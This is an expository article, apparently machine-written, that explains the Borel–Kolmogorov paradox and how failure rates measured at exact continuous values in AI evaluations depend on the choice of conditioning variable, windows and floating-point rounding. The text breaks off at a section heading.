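# Failure rates at exact continuous values: the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox in AI evaluation

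## Failure rates, exact values and events of probability zero

The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox is a result in probability theory about events that have probability zero but can still happen, such as a random point on a globe landing exactly on the equator. The probability of something else *given* such an event can depend on how one approaches the event as a limit. The paradox is named after the mathematicians Émile Borel and Andrey Kolmogorov, though Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* traces it back to Joseph Bertrand in 1889.

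An AI evaluation runs a model on many inputs and counts how often it fails. Sometimes the evaluator wants the failure rate at one exact value of something, and an exact value on a continuous scale typically has probability zero. The literature on AI evaluation does not appear to discuss the paradox by name, but it is easy to write down claims that might run into it. These three have invented numbers:

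- An agent that pays invoices fails 25% of the time when the amount field equals $5,000. (Failing means paying a disputed invoice without asking anyone.)
- A model fails 40% of the time when a certain activation reading equals 0.
- A model fails 10% of the time at one exact prompt embedding.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents on a page with one cheaper listing and counted any other choice as a failure. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. Failures were much less common with a 10% discount.

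An activation reading is a number computed from a model's internal state. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), the researchers average the internal state over attempts that passed, subtract the average over attempts that failed, and score each attempt by its projection onto the resulting direction. (That score depends on the model's response as well as the prompt. The reading in the invented claim comes from before the model starts to answer, so it depends on the prompt alone.)

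A language model first converts text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can also supply these numbers directly, without any text. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) does this with a Qwen3 model, moving along a continuous path from the embedding of "Perform addition modulo 17." to that of "Perform subtraction modulo 17."

The embedding claim is a different kind of claim from the other two, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

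### The rate on one complete input

Let x be a complete input, meaning everything the model receives. The *rate function* r(x) is the probability that the model fails when run on x. The outcome can vary even with x fixed, because a language model normally picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw. The same prompt can get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer.

Researchers already measure r(x) under other names. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability of a query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query-risk and show why a single run is a poor guide to it. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they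 sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one. So for most of those requests r(x) is small but not zero.

The value of r(x) does not depend on how often x occurs. That frequency is described by the *input distribution*, the probability distribution from which test or deployment inputs come. The test and deployment distributions can differ. Jones and colleagues write them separately, then assume that they match so that they can forecast one from the other. The overall failure rate is the average of r(x) over the input distribution.

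A *feature* is a number computed from an input, such as the amount on an invoice, the length of a prompt or an activation reading. Many inputs can have the same feature value.

### Zero divided by zero

The usual way to compute a probability "given" something is the ratio formula. For events A and B,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

Let A be "the agent fails" and B be "the amount is between $4,000 and $6,000". If 20% of all inputs fall in that range, and 5.07% of all inputs both fall in it and produce a failure, the failure rate given the range is well defined and equals 5.07/20, or about 25.3%.

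Now let B be "the amount is exactly $5,000", and treat the amount as continuous. A continuous feature has a *density*, a curve for which the area under it between two values is the probability that the feature falls between them. The height of the curve can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. The region under the curve at a single point has no width and therefore no area, so P(B) = 0. Failing and having an amount of exactly $5,000 cannot be more probable than having that amount, so P(A and B) = 0 as well. The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined.

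Such a *null event* can still occur, since every input has some amount. No choice of distribution can give every amount a positive probability, as Easwaran shows with a counting argument. At most n values can each have probability greater than 1/n, so all the values with positive probability can be listed by going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A continuous scale has more values than even an infinite list can hold, so some of them must have probability zero.

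Computers store only discrete values, so an exact value can have positive probability. Invoices, for example, come in whole cents, and people like round numbers. If one invoice in two hundred is for exactly $5,000, then P(B) = 0.005 and the ratio formula works, so the problem does not arise. Discreteness helps much less with a reading stored to many digits, where an evaluator may never see the same value twice and ends up with zero failures out of zero runs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes this happening with classifiers' confidence scores, few of which coincide exactly, so evaluators group similar ones into bins. For features like these, it is more useful to treat the values as continuous.

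Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that a conditional probability can be meaningful even when the ratio formula gives 0/0. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that some unrelated continuous quantity takes exactly the value it takes, is surely 1/2. Similarly, if r(x) = 0.3 on every input, the failure rate when the amount equals $5,000 should be 0.3. Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion, and that the ratio constrains it where the denominator is positive but does not define it. The standard mathematical repair is less radical than this proposal.

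### Conditioning on a variable

The repair is Kolmogorov's. Instead of asking about one value of the feature, take the feature as a whole, call it U, and look for a function g(u) that gives the right averages. "Right" means that for every set C of values with positive probability,

∫ g(u) p(u) du, taken over C, equals P(failure and U in C),

where p(u) is the density of U. Hájek sets Kolmogorov's condition beside the ratio formula in its multiplied-out form, P(A | B) P(B) = P(A and B), and the family resemblance is plain: the integral adds up that same product over very thin slices. The feature U is then the *conditioning variable*, and g(u) is the failure rate given U = u.

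When a joint density exists, g can be found by a fixed procedure, which *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (Yan, Mills and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The joint density is integrated to get the density of U alone, then divided by the density of U wherever that density is positive and finite.

In this invented example, the invoice agent always sees the same text apart from two numbers, the amount U and the disputed part V, both in units of $10,000. Since the disputed part cannot exceed the amount, let the joint density be 2 wherever 0 < v < u < 1, and zero elsewhere. That region is a triangle of area 1/2, so the total probability is 1. A complete input is a pair (u, v). Let the rate function be r(u, v) = v, so that an invoice for $5,000 with $2,000 in dispute produces a failure with probability 0.2.

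1. Density of the amount alone: integrating 2 over v from 0 to u gives p(u) = 2u.
2. Conditional density of the disputed part, given the amount: 2/(2u) = 1/u for v between 0 and u. So for a given amount, every possible disputed part is equally likely.
3. Average of r(u, v) = v with those weights: g(u) = u/2.

At u = 0.5 this gives 0.25, the figure in the invoice claim. It also agrees with the ratio formula where the ratio formula applies. The probability of an amount between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.20. The probability of such an amount together with a failure is the integral of (u/2)(2u) = u² over the same range, which is (0.216 − 0.064)/3 ≈ 0.0507. Those are the numbers from the $4,000–$6,000 calculation, and they give 0.253. With the narrower range from 0.49 to 0.51, the ratio is 0.25003. Yan and colleagues show that ranges of this kind always close in on the conditional-density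 answer, as long as the densities involved vary continuously. (Real prompts are not pairs of numbers, of course. Conditional probabilities still exist when joint densities do not; the density just makes them easy to compute.)

Changing g only at u = 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.9, leaves every integral unchanged, so the altered function also satisfies Kolmogorov's condition. Yan and colleagues discuss a similar change and call it trivial, because there is no chance of observing the one value at which the two versions differ. That seems right for someone forecasting how many failures a deployment will produce. It is less reassuring for someone making a claim about exactly $5,000, because the figure of 0.25 rests on failure rates at neighbouring amounts and the assumption that the rate does not jump.

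They also disagree with Hájek here. He wants a value for the probability given the event on its own. They reply that nobody should hope to define one, because a number attached to one isolated null event leads to no facts about events of positive probability, whereas a whole function g can be integrated to recover such facts. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov also rejected conditional probability for an isolated hypothesis of probability zero and allowed it only where the hypothesis belongs to a partition, a family of non-overlapping events that covers every case. The *level sets* of a feature, each containing all the inputs that share one value, form a partition. Evaluators mostly care about failure rates because these rates predict failures, so the function seems more useful to them.

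### Two questions behind the word "given"

"The failure rate given x" and "the failure rate given that the amount is $5,000" require different information, although the phrases look similar.

The complete input (0.5, 0.2), the $5,000 invoice with $2,000 in dispute, has failure rate r(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. This exact pair has probability zero under the input distribution, but that doesn't matter, because the evaluator can enter the invoice and run the agent on it 10,000 times without dividing by P(B).

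If only the amount is specified, the level set U = 0.5 contains every invoice for $5,000, with a disputed part anywhere from nothing to the full sum, and r ranges from 0 to 0.5 across it. Getting a single number for the whole set requires averaging r, and the result depends on the weights. Equal weights gave 0.25. If small disputes were more common, and the weights fell linearly to zero as the disputed part approached $5,000, the average would be about 0.167, even though the agent and r would be unchanged.

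In real models, failure probabilities within a level set can vary far more than that. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimate that Phi-4 (a small open-weight model) answers the original wording harmfully with probability 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ and one of the rewordings with probability 0.19. If a feature took the same value on those two prompts and on no others, the failure rate at that value would be about 0.095 with equal weights. It would be about 0.0019, fifty times lower, if the reworded version made up only 1% of the traffic on the two prompts.

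A well-known evaluation result has this averaged form. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits a curve for the probability that an agent succeeds as a function of that duration, and reports the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to a success probability of 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) at duration t, where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. The duration t is a feature that many different tasks could share. A forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, objects that the method treats tasks of the same length as equally hard, and adds a random difficulty term for each task. Whichever model fits better, the height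 of a success curve at two hours is best read as an average over two-hour tasks, not as the success probability 1 − r(x) for any one of them.

Calibration has the same structure. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if, among the inputs to which it assigns probability t, the predicted outcome happens a fraction t of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that always predicting the overall rate passes this test. In the invoice example, the overall failure rate is the integral of u² from 0 to 1, or 1/3. A monitor that assigned every invoice a failure probability of 1/3 would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish a harmless invoice from one on which the agent nearly always fails.

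The embedding claim is therefore about r(x) if the embedding covers everything the model receives. In the Qwen3 experiment, it effectively does, because the researchers vary seven instruction slots and hold the rest of the input fixed, which makes each point on the path a complete input. The reading claim is about an average over every prompt that produces a reading of 0. The invoice claim is also about an average, unless the evaluator has fixed the rest of the invoice.

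For a range of amounts with positive probability, the input distribution determines the weights through the ratio formula. At exactly $5,000, the weights also depend on the conditioning variable. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) attributes the problem to the fact that measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability, cannot distinguish a null event from the empty event, which contains no outcomes. The equal weights in the example came from conditioning on the amount. Another variable can have the same set of $5,000 invoices as one of its level sets but give them different weights, which is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Changing the variable affects only the weight of each v, not the value of r(0.5, v).

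## How shrinking windows give one exact event several failure rates

The classic example of a null event with two competing sets of weights is a circle on a globe, and it grew out of a mistake. In 1889 Bertrand asked for the chance that two random points on a sphere lie within 10 arcminutes (a sixth of a degree) of each other. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* gives both of his answers. The first compares areas. The region within 10 arcminutes of a fixed point covers about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ of the surface. The second uses the great circle through the two points, which cuts the sphere in half. That circle contains 2,160 arcs of 10 arcminutes, and two of them touch the fixed point, so the chance seems to be 2/2,160, or about 9.3 × 10⁻⁴, over 400 times higher. Bertrand thought the two answers equally valid.

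Borel replied in 1909 that the great-circle answer was wrong, because it gives equal arcs of the circle equal chances. A circle has no width, so the second point has probability zero of landing on it. Borel therefore replaced the circle with a thin bundle of great circles through the first point. The bundle is widest 90 degrees from that point and narrows to nothing at the point itself, so the second point is much more likely to be far away than close by.

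Borel's bundle is a *window*, a set of positive probability around a null event that we can narrow towards that event. The ratio formula gives a conditional probability for every window, so we can ask what value these probabilities approach as the window narrows. But the bundle is not the only window around the circle.

### A random point on a meridian

Suppose the first point is the north pole. The great circles through it are meridian circles, and we ask where a random point lies on a given one. Let ℓ be the point's latitude. Circles of latitude shrink towards the poles (at 60° north, the circle has half the radius of the equator), so a small patch of fixed size in degrees has an area proportional to cos ℓ. Datta (2026) therefore writes the joint density of latitude and longitude as cos ℓ/(4π) in *The Man Who Tamed Uncertainty*.

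- **A window of longitudes** contains every point whose longitude is within ε of the meridian. It looks like a thin slice of an orange, wide at the equator and pointed at the poles. As ε shrinks, the density of the latitude approaches (cos ℓ)/2. The chance of lying within 30° of the equator is the integral of this from −30° to 30°, which is sin 30° = 1/2.
- **A window of distances** contains every point within a distance ε of the meridian circle. It is a belt of constant width, so equal arcs get equal shares. Of the circle's 360 degrees, 120 lie within 30° of the equator, so the chance is 1/3.

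The belt is also a window of latitudes: if the globe is turned on its side so that the meridian circle becomes the equator of a new grid, the belt consists of the points whose new latitude is close to 0. The belt and the slice both shrink to the same circle, and the point has the same uniform distribution in both cases. According to *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, the middle half of the probability runs from 45° south to 45° north for the belt, but only from 30° south to 30° north for the slice.

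Borel also considered how one could determine that a point lies on a given meridian. Astronomical observations measure an angle, and the same error in the angle covers more ground at the equator than near the poles. Surveyors could instead lay lines of markers along many meridians, but the markers would have to be thinner towards the poles to avoid overlapping. Both procedures correspond to the slice, so both support the cosine. Kolmogorov discussed the puzzle in his 1933 book and drew from it his rule that conditioning on a null event requires a partition around it. A meridian circle can belong to the family of all meridian circles through two poles or to the family of all circles parallel to it, and the weights along the circle depend on which family is used.

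### A payment that equals the limit

Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, think the sphere obscures the issue, because the same thing happens on a flat surface. The invented example below uses a flat surface, which is also closer to an AI evaluation.

An agent makes payments from accounts that have spending limits. Each input consists of a payment amount X and an account limit Y, both in units of $10,000. X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent fails with probability X whatever the limit is, so the rate function is r(x, y) = x, and the overall failure rate is 1/2. A tester suspects trouble at the boundary and asks for the failure rate on the null event X = Y, where the payment exactly equals the limit.

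In a square with the amount X along the bottom and the limit Y up the side, probability is area and the event X = Y is the diagonal. The failure rate over any region is the average of X over that region. Here are three ways to shrink a region to the diagonal.

A window on the difference keeps the inputs with |X − Y| ≤ ε. These form a strip of constant width, except where the corners of the square clip its two ends. Rotating the square by half a turn maps the strip onto itself and replaces X with 1 − X, so the average of X is exactly 1/2 for every ε.

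A window on the ratio keeps the inputs with X/Y close to 1. These form a wedge with its tip at the bottom left corner, where both amounts are 0. The wedge's width at amount x is proportional to x, so the density of the amounts approaches 2x as the window shrinks. The limiting failure rate is the integral of x · 2x from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Windows on the difference between log amounts give the same limit, since ln X − ln Y is the logarithm of the ratio.

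A window based on squares keeps the inputs with |X² − Y²| ≤ ε. Because X² − Y² = (X − Y)(X + Y), the difference X − Y can be as large as about ε/(2x) near amount x. The band is therefore widest near the bottom left corner and narrows towards the top right. Its width is proportional to 1/x, and the integral of 1/x down to 0 is infinite, so as ε shrinks, a growing share of its area lies in the region of tiny payments. The agent almost never fails there, so the failure rate goes to 0.

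These are the failure rates inside windows of finite size, with ε measured on each window's own scale:

| ε | Difference of amounts | Difference of log amounts | Difference of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.651 | 0.378 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.665 | 0.276 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.213 |
| 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.123 |

The rate in the squares column falls very slowly, roughly as 2/(2.39 + ln(1/ε)). It would drop below 5% only once ε reached about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so no tester would ever observe the limit of 0. Squared payments are also not a natural scale.

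The other two columns are harder to dismiss because a tester could reasonably be told to use either window. At ε = 0.01, the difference window contains payments within $100 of the limit, and the log window contains payments within about 1% of it. Two testers who each use one of these windows will report failure rates of 50% and 66.5% for the same agent on the same input distribution, and narrowing the windows will not make the rates agree.

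The windows belong to three different conditioning variables, X − Y, ln X − ln Y and X² − Y². All three equal 0 exactly on the diagonal, but their other level sets differ: lines parallel to the diagonal, lines through the corner, and hyperbolas. The density procedure from Yan and colleagues gives the same answers as the windows in the first two cases. For X − Y, the joint density with X is 1 along the diagonal, so all amounts are equally likely. For ln X − ln Y, the joint density is x, which integrates to 1/2, and dividing by 1/2 gives a conditional density of 2x. For X² − Y², the density of the conditioning variable is infinite at 0. The procedure requires a finite density, so it gives no answer there, even though the windows still have a limit.

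### The case for one half

Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too*, examine many people's first reaction, which is that 1/2 must be the correct answer and the ratio window is some kind of trick. In their physical version of the example, two projectiles hit two obstacles, and their speeds afterwards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 metre per second. Windows on the difference between the speeds give a probability of 1/2 that the first projectile is faster than 1/2 metre per second, given that the speeds are equal. Windows on the ratio give a larger probability, which is 3/4 under the density 2x.

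One argument for 1/2 is that "close" means separated by a small difference. Meehan and Zhang reply with two counties that had populations of 10 and 20 in 1918, and 100 and 110 in 2018. The difference is 10 in both years, but in a clear sense the populations were closer in 2018. They also imagine people who measure speed on a logarithmic scale. These people could agree that differences are the natural measure of closeness and still get the ratio answer. The payment example has the same problem, since finance departments set tolerances in both dollars and percentages.

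A match between two independent quantities often gives information about each of them, so the limit's lack of influence on the amount doesn't make a match between them uninformative. Suppose two independent coins each land heads with probability 0.6. If they land the same way up, the probability that each is heads rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, because a match favours the outcome that was already more likely.

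That suggests restricting the argument to uniform quantities, where no value is more likely than another. Meehan and Zhang prove that the restricted version holds whenever a match has positive probability. In that case, if two independent quantities are uniform over the same values, learning that they match does not change the distribution of either. They also prove a converse, that if the two share a non-uniform distribution, learning that they match changes it.

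It would be natural to extend both results to null events, but together they then give a contradiction. The speeds are uniform, so equal speeds should say nothing about how fast the projectiles are. The kinetic energies, which are proportional to the squares of the speeds, are not uniform, so equal energies should say something about it. But for projectiles of equal mass, equal speeds and equal energies are the same event. (Amounts and log amounts would lead to the same contradiction.)

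Meehan and Zhang conclude that two attractive claims cannot both be true: that the description of the set-up determines the probability, and that two descriptions of the same event must give the same probability. They keep the second and reject the first, at least for physical probabilities. On their view, there is a true value, but it depends on physical facts that the description left out. The description doesn't seem to determine the probability in the payment example either, since nothing in "independent and uniform" favours dollars over per cent.

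Hájek's proposal to treat conditional probability as the basic notion allows a value at X = Y, but it doesn't determine that value either. According to Meehan and Zhang, for any answer that some sequence of windows produces, there is a basic conditional probability function that gives the same answer and fits everything else in the set-up.

### A weight for every scale

All three windows in the payment example have the form |φ(X) − φ(Y)| ≤ ε. Here φ is a smooth scale for measuring amounts, such as φ(x) = x, ln x or x², that either always rises or always falls.

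1. Fix an amount x. For limits y close to x, φ(y) − φ(x) is approximately φ′(x)(y − x), where φ′(x) is the slope of the scale at x.
2. So y falls in the window when it is within about ε/|φ′(x)| of x, and the band's height above x is about 2ε/|φ′(x)|.
3. The factor 2ε is the same for every x, so it cancels in the ratio formula. The remaining weight on amount x is 1/|φ′(x)|.

The failure rate at X = Y is then

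∫ x/|φ′(x)| dx ÷ ∫ 1/|φ′(x)| dx, both taken from 0 to 1.

Where the scale is steep, a small change in the amount uses up the whole tolerance, so the window admits fewer inputs there. If the inputs were not uniform, the weight would also include their joint density at (x, x). (For variables that are not differences of this form, the gradient takes over the role of the slope.)

For the powers φ(x) = xᵖ with p below 2 and not equal to 0, the formula simplifies to (2 − p)/(3 − p). Windows on square roots give a failure rate of 0.6, and windows on reciprocals give 0.75. Solving for p shows that p = (2 − 3t)/(1 − t) gives a failure rate of t. A tester who wanted to report 25% could use p = 5/3, and one who wanted 90% could use p = −7. A rate of 2/3 would require p = 0, which is excluded, but windows on logarithms give that rate. So every failure rate strictly between 0 and 1 is the limit of some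 family of windows around the same diagonal, with no change to the agent or the input distribution.

The whole distribution of amounts along the diagonal is almost as flexible as the average. For any positive, continuous density h(x), choosing a scale with slope 1/h(x) gives the amounts density h(x). Meehan and Zhang credit the general result to a 2002 paper by Arnold and Robertson called *The Conditional Distribution of X Given X=Y Can Be Almost Anything!*

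Windows change only the weights, so as long as r is continuous near the diagonal, the failure rate must lie between the smallest and largest values of r on the diagonal. The payment agent's r ranges from 0 to 1. If it stayed between 0.29 and 0.31 on the diagonal, every choice of scale would give a failure rate in that range.

### The exam question

The best-known version of the paradox on a flat plane began with a statistics exam. *Borel Paradox*, a set of course notes, retells the story from a 1998 paper by Proschan and Presnell. The exam asked for the distribution of Y given that Y = X, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables, each with a bell-shaped density centred on 0. Some students took the condition to mean Y − X = 0, and others took it to mean Y/X = 1. Both readings are correct, but they lead to different distributions.

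The weight formula gives both answers. Along the diagonal, the joint density is proportional to exp(−x²).

- The difference has constant weight, so the density stays proportional to exp(−x²), and 0 is the most likely value.
- The ratio has weight |x|, so the density is |x| exp(−x²). It vanishes at 0 and has peaks at about −0.71 and 0.71.

If a model failed exactly when |X| < 0.5, its failure rate given the match would be 52% under the difference reading and 22% under the ratio reading. Bungert and Wacker work through a mirror image of this example, with X + Y = 0 in place of X = Y. They also consider the variable (X + Y) exp((X − Y)²), which is 0 exactly when X + Y is. On that line, the extra factor equals exp(4x²), which narrows the window as x moves away from 0 and makes the density proportional to exp(−5x²). The failure rate would then be 89%.

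*Towards Machine Wald* (2015) presents a theorem suggesting that the paradox is generic and not confined to toy cases. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) concludes that, in practice, anyone who wants a probability given a bare null event has to specify the windows that converge to it.

A third reading of the exam question used a yes/no variable that equals 1 when Y = X and 0 otherwise. This seems to be the most literal reading, and it is close to what code does when it checks two numbers for equality. But the variable equals 0 with probability 1, so Kolmogorov's condition does not constrain the conditional probabilities when it equals 1.

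### Counting exact matches on a computer

One objection is that stored values are discrete, so the tester can count the failures among exact matches without using a window.

That does give a single answer, but the answer depends on how the software rounds, and finer rounding doesn't make the dependence go away.

If the software rounds amounts and limits to one of N equally spaced values, each with probability 1/N, then both numbers round to any given value with probability 1/N². The matches are therefore spread evenly over the amounts, and the failure rate among them is 1/2. With whole cents up to $10,000, N is a million, and about one input in a million is a match.

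Most software instead stores fractional numbers as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. The intervals from 1/8 to 1/4, from 1/4 to 1/2, and from 1/2 to 1 each contain the same number, n, of floating-point numbers, so the spacing between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Suppose the software rounds each amount and each limit to the nearest floating-point number.

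1. Between 1/2 and 1, neighbouring values are 1/(2n) apart, so an amount rounds to any particular one with probability 1/(2n). The amount and the limit both do so with probability 1/(4n²). Adding up over the n values gives a match probability of 1/(4n).
2. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the spacing is half as large, and the match probability is 1/(16n). Each range further down contributes a quarter as much as the one above it.
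3. The total is (1/n)(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 1/(3n). Of all matches, 3/4 are therefore in the top range, 3/16 in the next, 3/64 in the one after that, and so on.
4. The average amounts in these ranges are 3/4, 3/8, 3/16 and so on. The failure rate among matches is (3/4)(3/4) + (3/16)(3/8) + (3/64)(3/16) + … = (9/16)(1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …) = (9/16)(8/7) = 9/14, or about 0.64.

The failure rate among matches does not depend on the count n. In the common 32-bit format, n is 2²³ and about one input in 25 million is a match. Matches are far rarer in a 64-bit format, but their failure rate is still 9/14, so adding digits does not move it towards 1/2.

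On a drawing of the square, "both numbers round to the same value" is a chain of small boxes along the diagonal. A box with side s has area s², and it takes 1/s of them to cover one unit of the amount scale, so the chain's area per unit is s. Each amount is therefore weighted by the spacing of the stored values around it. Equal steps give boxes of equal size, which weight all amounts equally, as the strip does. Floating-point boxes double in size at each power of two, so they roughly follow the wedge, and their answer of 9/14 is close to the ratio answer of 2/3. Meehan and Zhang make a similar point about the projectiles, that rounding to equal steps of speed and rounding to equal steps of energy give different answers even as the steps shrink to zero.

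So the rounding does the same job as a window, and it may come from a part of the software that the tester never looks at. Amounts that someone rounded to whole cents remain equally spaced when a program stores them as floating-point numbers, provided it stores the limits the same way. They give 1/2. Amounts and limits that come straight out of a calculation, with no rounding except the computer's own, would give about 9/14 under the assumptions of this example. The same equality check in the test code would then produce either figure. (Many random-number generators produce equally spaced values, so a quick simulation of the floating-point case can misleadingly return 1/2.)

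In practice, the tester may have no matches to count. *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (Stein and Staton, 2023) describes this problem for statistical models written as programs. If a program draws a number from a bell curve and keeps only the runs in which the number equals 40, it rejects every run, because that event has probability zero in the mathematical model. Stein and Staton therefore treat checking for equality and conditioning on equality as different operations. A tester with no matches will probably allow a small tolerance instead, and must then choose whether to set it in dollars or in per cent.

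## Which changes of scale alter the answer

In the payment example, switching from dollars to log dollars changed the failure rate at X = Y from 1/2 to 2/3. A reader might conclude that a failure rate at an exact value depends on the units. Mosegaard and Curtis (2024), in *Inconsistency and Acausality in Bayesian Inference for Physical Problems*, argue more generally that conditional densities change with the choice of parameters, and that Bayesian inference therefore does too.

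Not every change of scale alters the failure rate. The invoice agent fails 25% of the time when the amount equals $5,000, whether we write the amount in dollars or log dollars. The tester in the payment example did more than change units, because ln X − ln Y has different level sets from X − Y, and the failure rate at an exact value depends on the level sets.

### Relabelling one variable

A *relabelling* is a one-to-one change of a feature's scale. Let U be the invoice amount, W = k(U) the relabelled amount, and g(u) the failure rate given U = u. Then the failure rate given W = k(u) is also g(u).

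1. Exactly the same inputs have W = k(u) as have U = u, so U and W have the same level sets.
2. Any event that we can describe in terms of W, such as "the log amount is between 8 and 9", we can also describe in terms of U, and vice versa.
3. Kolmogorov's condition involves U only through events of this kind, so the same function with relabelled values satisfies the condition for W.

The measure theory that Yan and colleagues set out defines the probability given a variable as the probability given its σ-algebra (sigma-algebra), the collection of events that the variable can describe. Relabelling the variable does not change that collection, so it does not change the probability.

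The density procedure gives the same answer. In the invoice example, the joint density was 2 and the density of the amount was 2u. A small step dw on the log scale covers u·dw of the amount, so changing to that scale multiplies both densities by u, giving 2u and 2u². Their ratio is still 1/u, so the failure rate is still u/2.

Finite windows on the dollar and log scales give slightly different failure rates. A window of 10% either side of $5,000 gives 0.2508, and a window of 0.1 either side on the log scale, which runs from $4,524 to $5,526, gives 0.2521. With windows a tenth as wide, both give 0.2500. Yan and colleagues point out that a window could extend twice as far above the value as below it. It only has to consist of whole level sets, and relabelling only changes how fast the window shrinks on each side.

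Converting a monitor's output from a probability t of failure to its logit, ln(t/(1 − t)), does not change the failure rate at a given score. The inputs with a probability score of 0.9 are the same inputs that have a logit of about 2.197.

A change of scale that isn't one-to-one can merge level sets. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* gives an example in which X follows a bell curve centred on 0 and someone observes that X² = 4, so X is equally likely to be −2 or 2. Now suppose a log records how far each payment is from its limit but not whether it is over or under. If the agent fails on 10% of payments that are $500 under the limit and 50% of those that are $500 over, and the two are equally common, the failure rate at a distance of $500 is 30%.

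Relabelling can also move the peak of a density without changing failure rates. Suppose the log amounts of failed payments follow a bell curve centred on ln 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1. Failures are then densest at $5,000 on the log scale but at about $1,840 on the dollar scale. Mosegaard and Curtis give an example of this kind using the temperature and density of a gas. Yan and colleagues accept it, but see it as a defect of using the peak as an estimate. So the claim "failures are most concentrated at $5,000" depends on the scale, unlike the claim "the agent fails 25% of the time at $5,000".

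Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, found a case where even switching from metres to centimetres changes the answer. A program draws a person's height from a bell curve centred on 1.7 metres, then tosses a coin and takes into account a measurement of 2.0 metres only if it lands heads. In the programming language Anglican, the average height was about 1.81 metres. The same program written in centimetres gave about 170 centimetres.

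The answer changes with the units because the program weights each heads run by a probability density, in units of "per metre", and each tails run by the number 1. Switching to centimetres divides the density by 100 and leaves the 1 unchanged, so the heads runs contribute almost nothing to the answer. A change of units cancels only if it multiplies every weight by the same factor. This dependence on units doesn't contradict the proof, because the program never conditions on a single variable that has a value in every run.

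### The weight on a level set

To see when such factors cancel, we need a formula for the weights. The *gradient* of a feature f at an input x lists how fast f rises along each coordinate. Its length, |∇f(x)|, is the rate of rise in the steepest direction, which is perpendicular to the level set. On a hiking map, the level sets are contour lines, which lie close together where the hill is steep.

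Let ρ(x) be the density of the input distribution, and take the window |f − s| ≤ ε around the level set f = s.

The reasoning is the same as for the payment windows, with the gradient in place of the slope. The window's thickness at x is about 2ε/|∇f(x)|, so the part of the window around a piece of the level set of short length dS has probability about ρ(x) · 2ε/|∇f(x)| · dS. The factor 2ε cancels as before.

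The weight at x is therefore ρ(x)/|∇f(x)|, and the failure rate given f = s is

∫ r(x) ρ(x)/|∇f(x)| dS ÷ ∫ ρ(x)/|∇f(x)| dS, both taken over the level set f = s.

With more than two coordinates, dS is a small piece of surface instead of a length. The weight 1/|φ′(x)| for windows on φ(X) − φ(Y) is a special case, because the gradient of that difference has length √2·|φ′(x)| on the diagonal and the √2 cancels.

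A theorem called the *coarea formula* turns this sketch into a proof. For any well-behaved function G,

∫ G(x) |∇f(x)| dx = ∫ ( ∫ G(x) dS over the level set f = t ) dt.

The left side sums over all inputs at once, and the right side sums along each level set and then across the level sets. Let G be r(x)ρ(x)/|∇f(x)| wherever f(x) lies in some set C, and 0 elsewhere. The gradient cancels on the left, leaving P(failure and f in C), so the weights satisfy Kolmogorov's condition. The argument needs the gradient to be nonzero because the weight divides by it.

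Bungert and Wacker use the coarea formula to identify when the gradient doesn't affect the answer. If the gradient has the same length everywhere on the level set, the window around the set has constant width and only the input density matters. For points in a plane, conditioning on distance from the origin gives rings of even thickness. Conditioning on direction gives wedges that widen with distance, so a point at distance u from the origin gets an extra weight of u. Similarly, the slice around a meridian narrows toward the poles because the gradient of longitude is larger there.

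Relabelling f as k(f) multiplies its gradient by k′(f). Every input on the level set f = s has the same value of f, so the multiplier is k′(s) for all of them and cancels out of the failure rate. For example, if f is the invoice amount in units of $10,000 and k is the natural log, the multiplier is 1/0.5 = 2 for every $5,000 invoice.

Cubing f does not change the limit of the failure rate, because the window |f³| ≤ ε contains the same inputs as the window |f| ≤ ε^(1/3). This holds even though the formula does not apply at f = 0, where the slope of f³ is zero.

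Changing the scale of the inputs doesn't alter the answer either, as long as each input keeps the same value of f. Measuring X and Y in log dollars changes ρ, |∇f| and dS, but these changes must cancel because Kolmogorov's condition involves only failures, probabilities and the values of f.

### Dividing by something that varies

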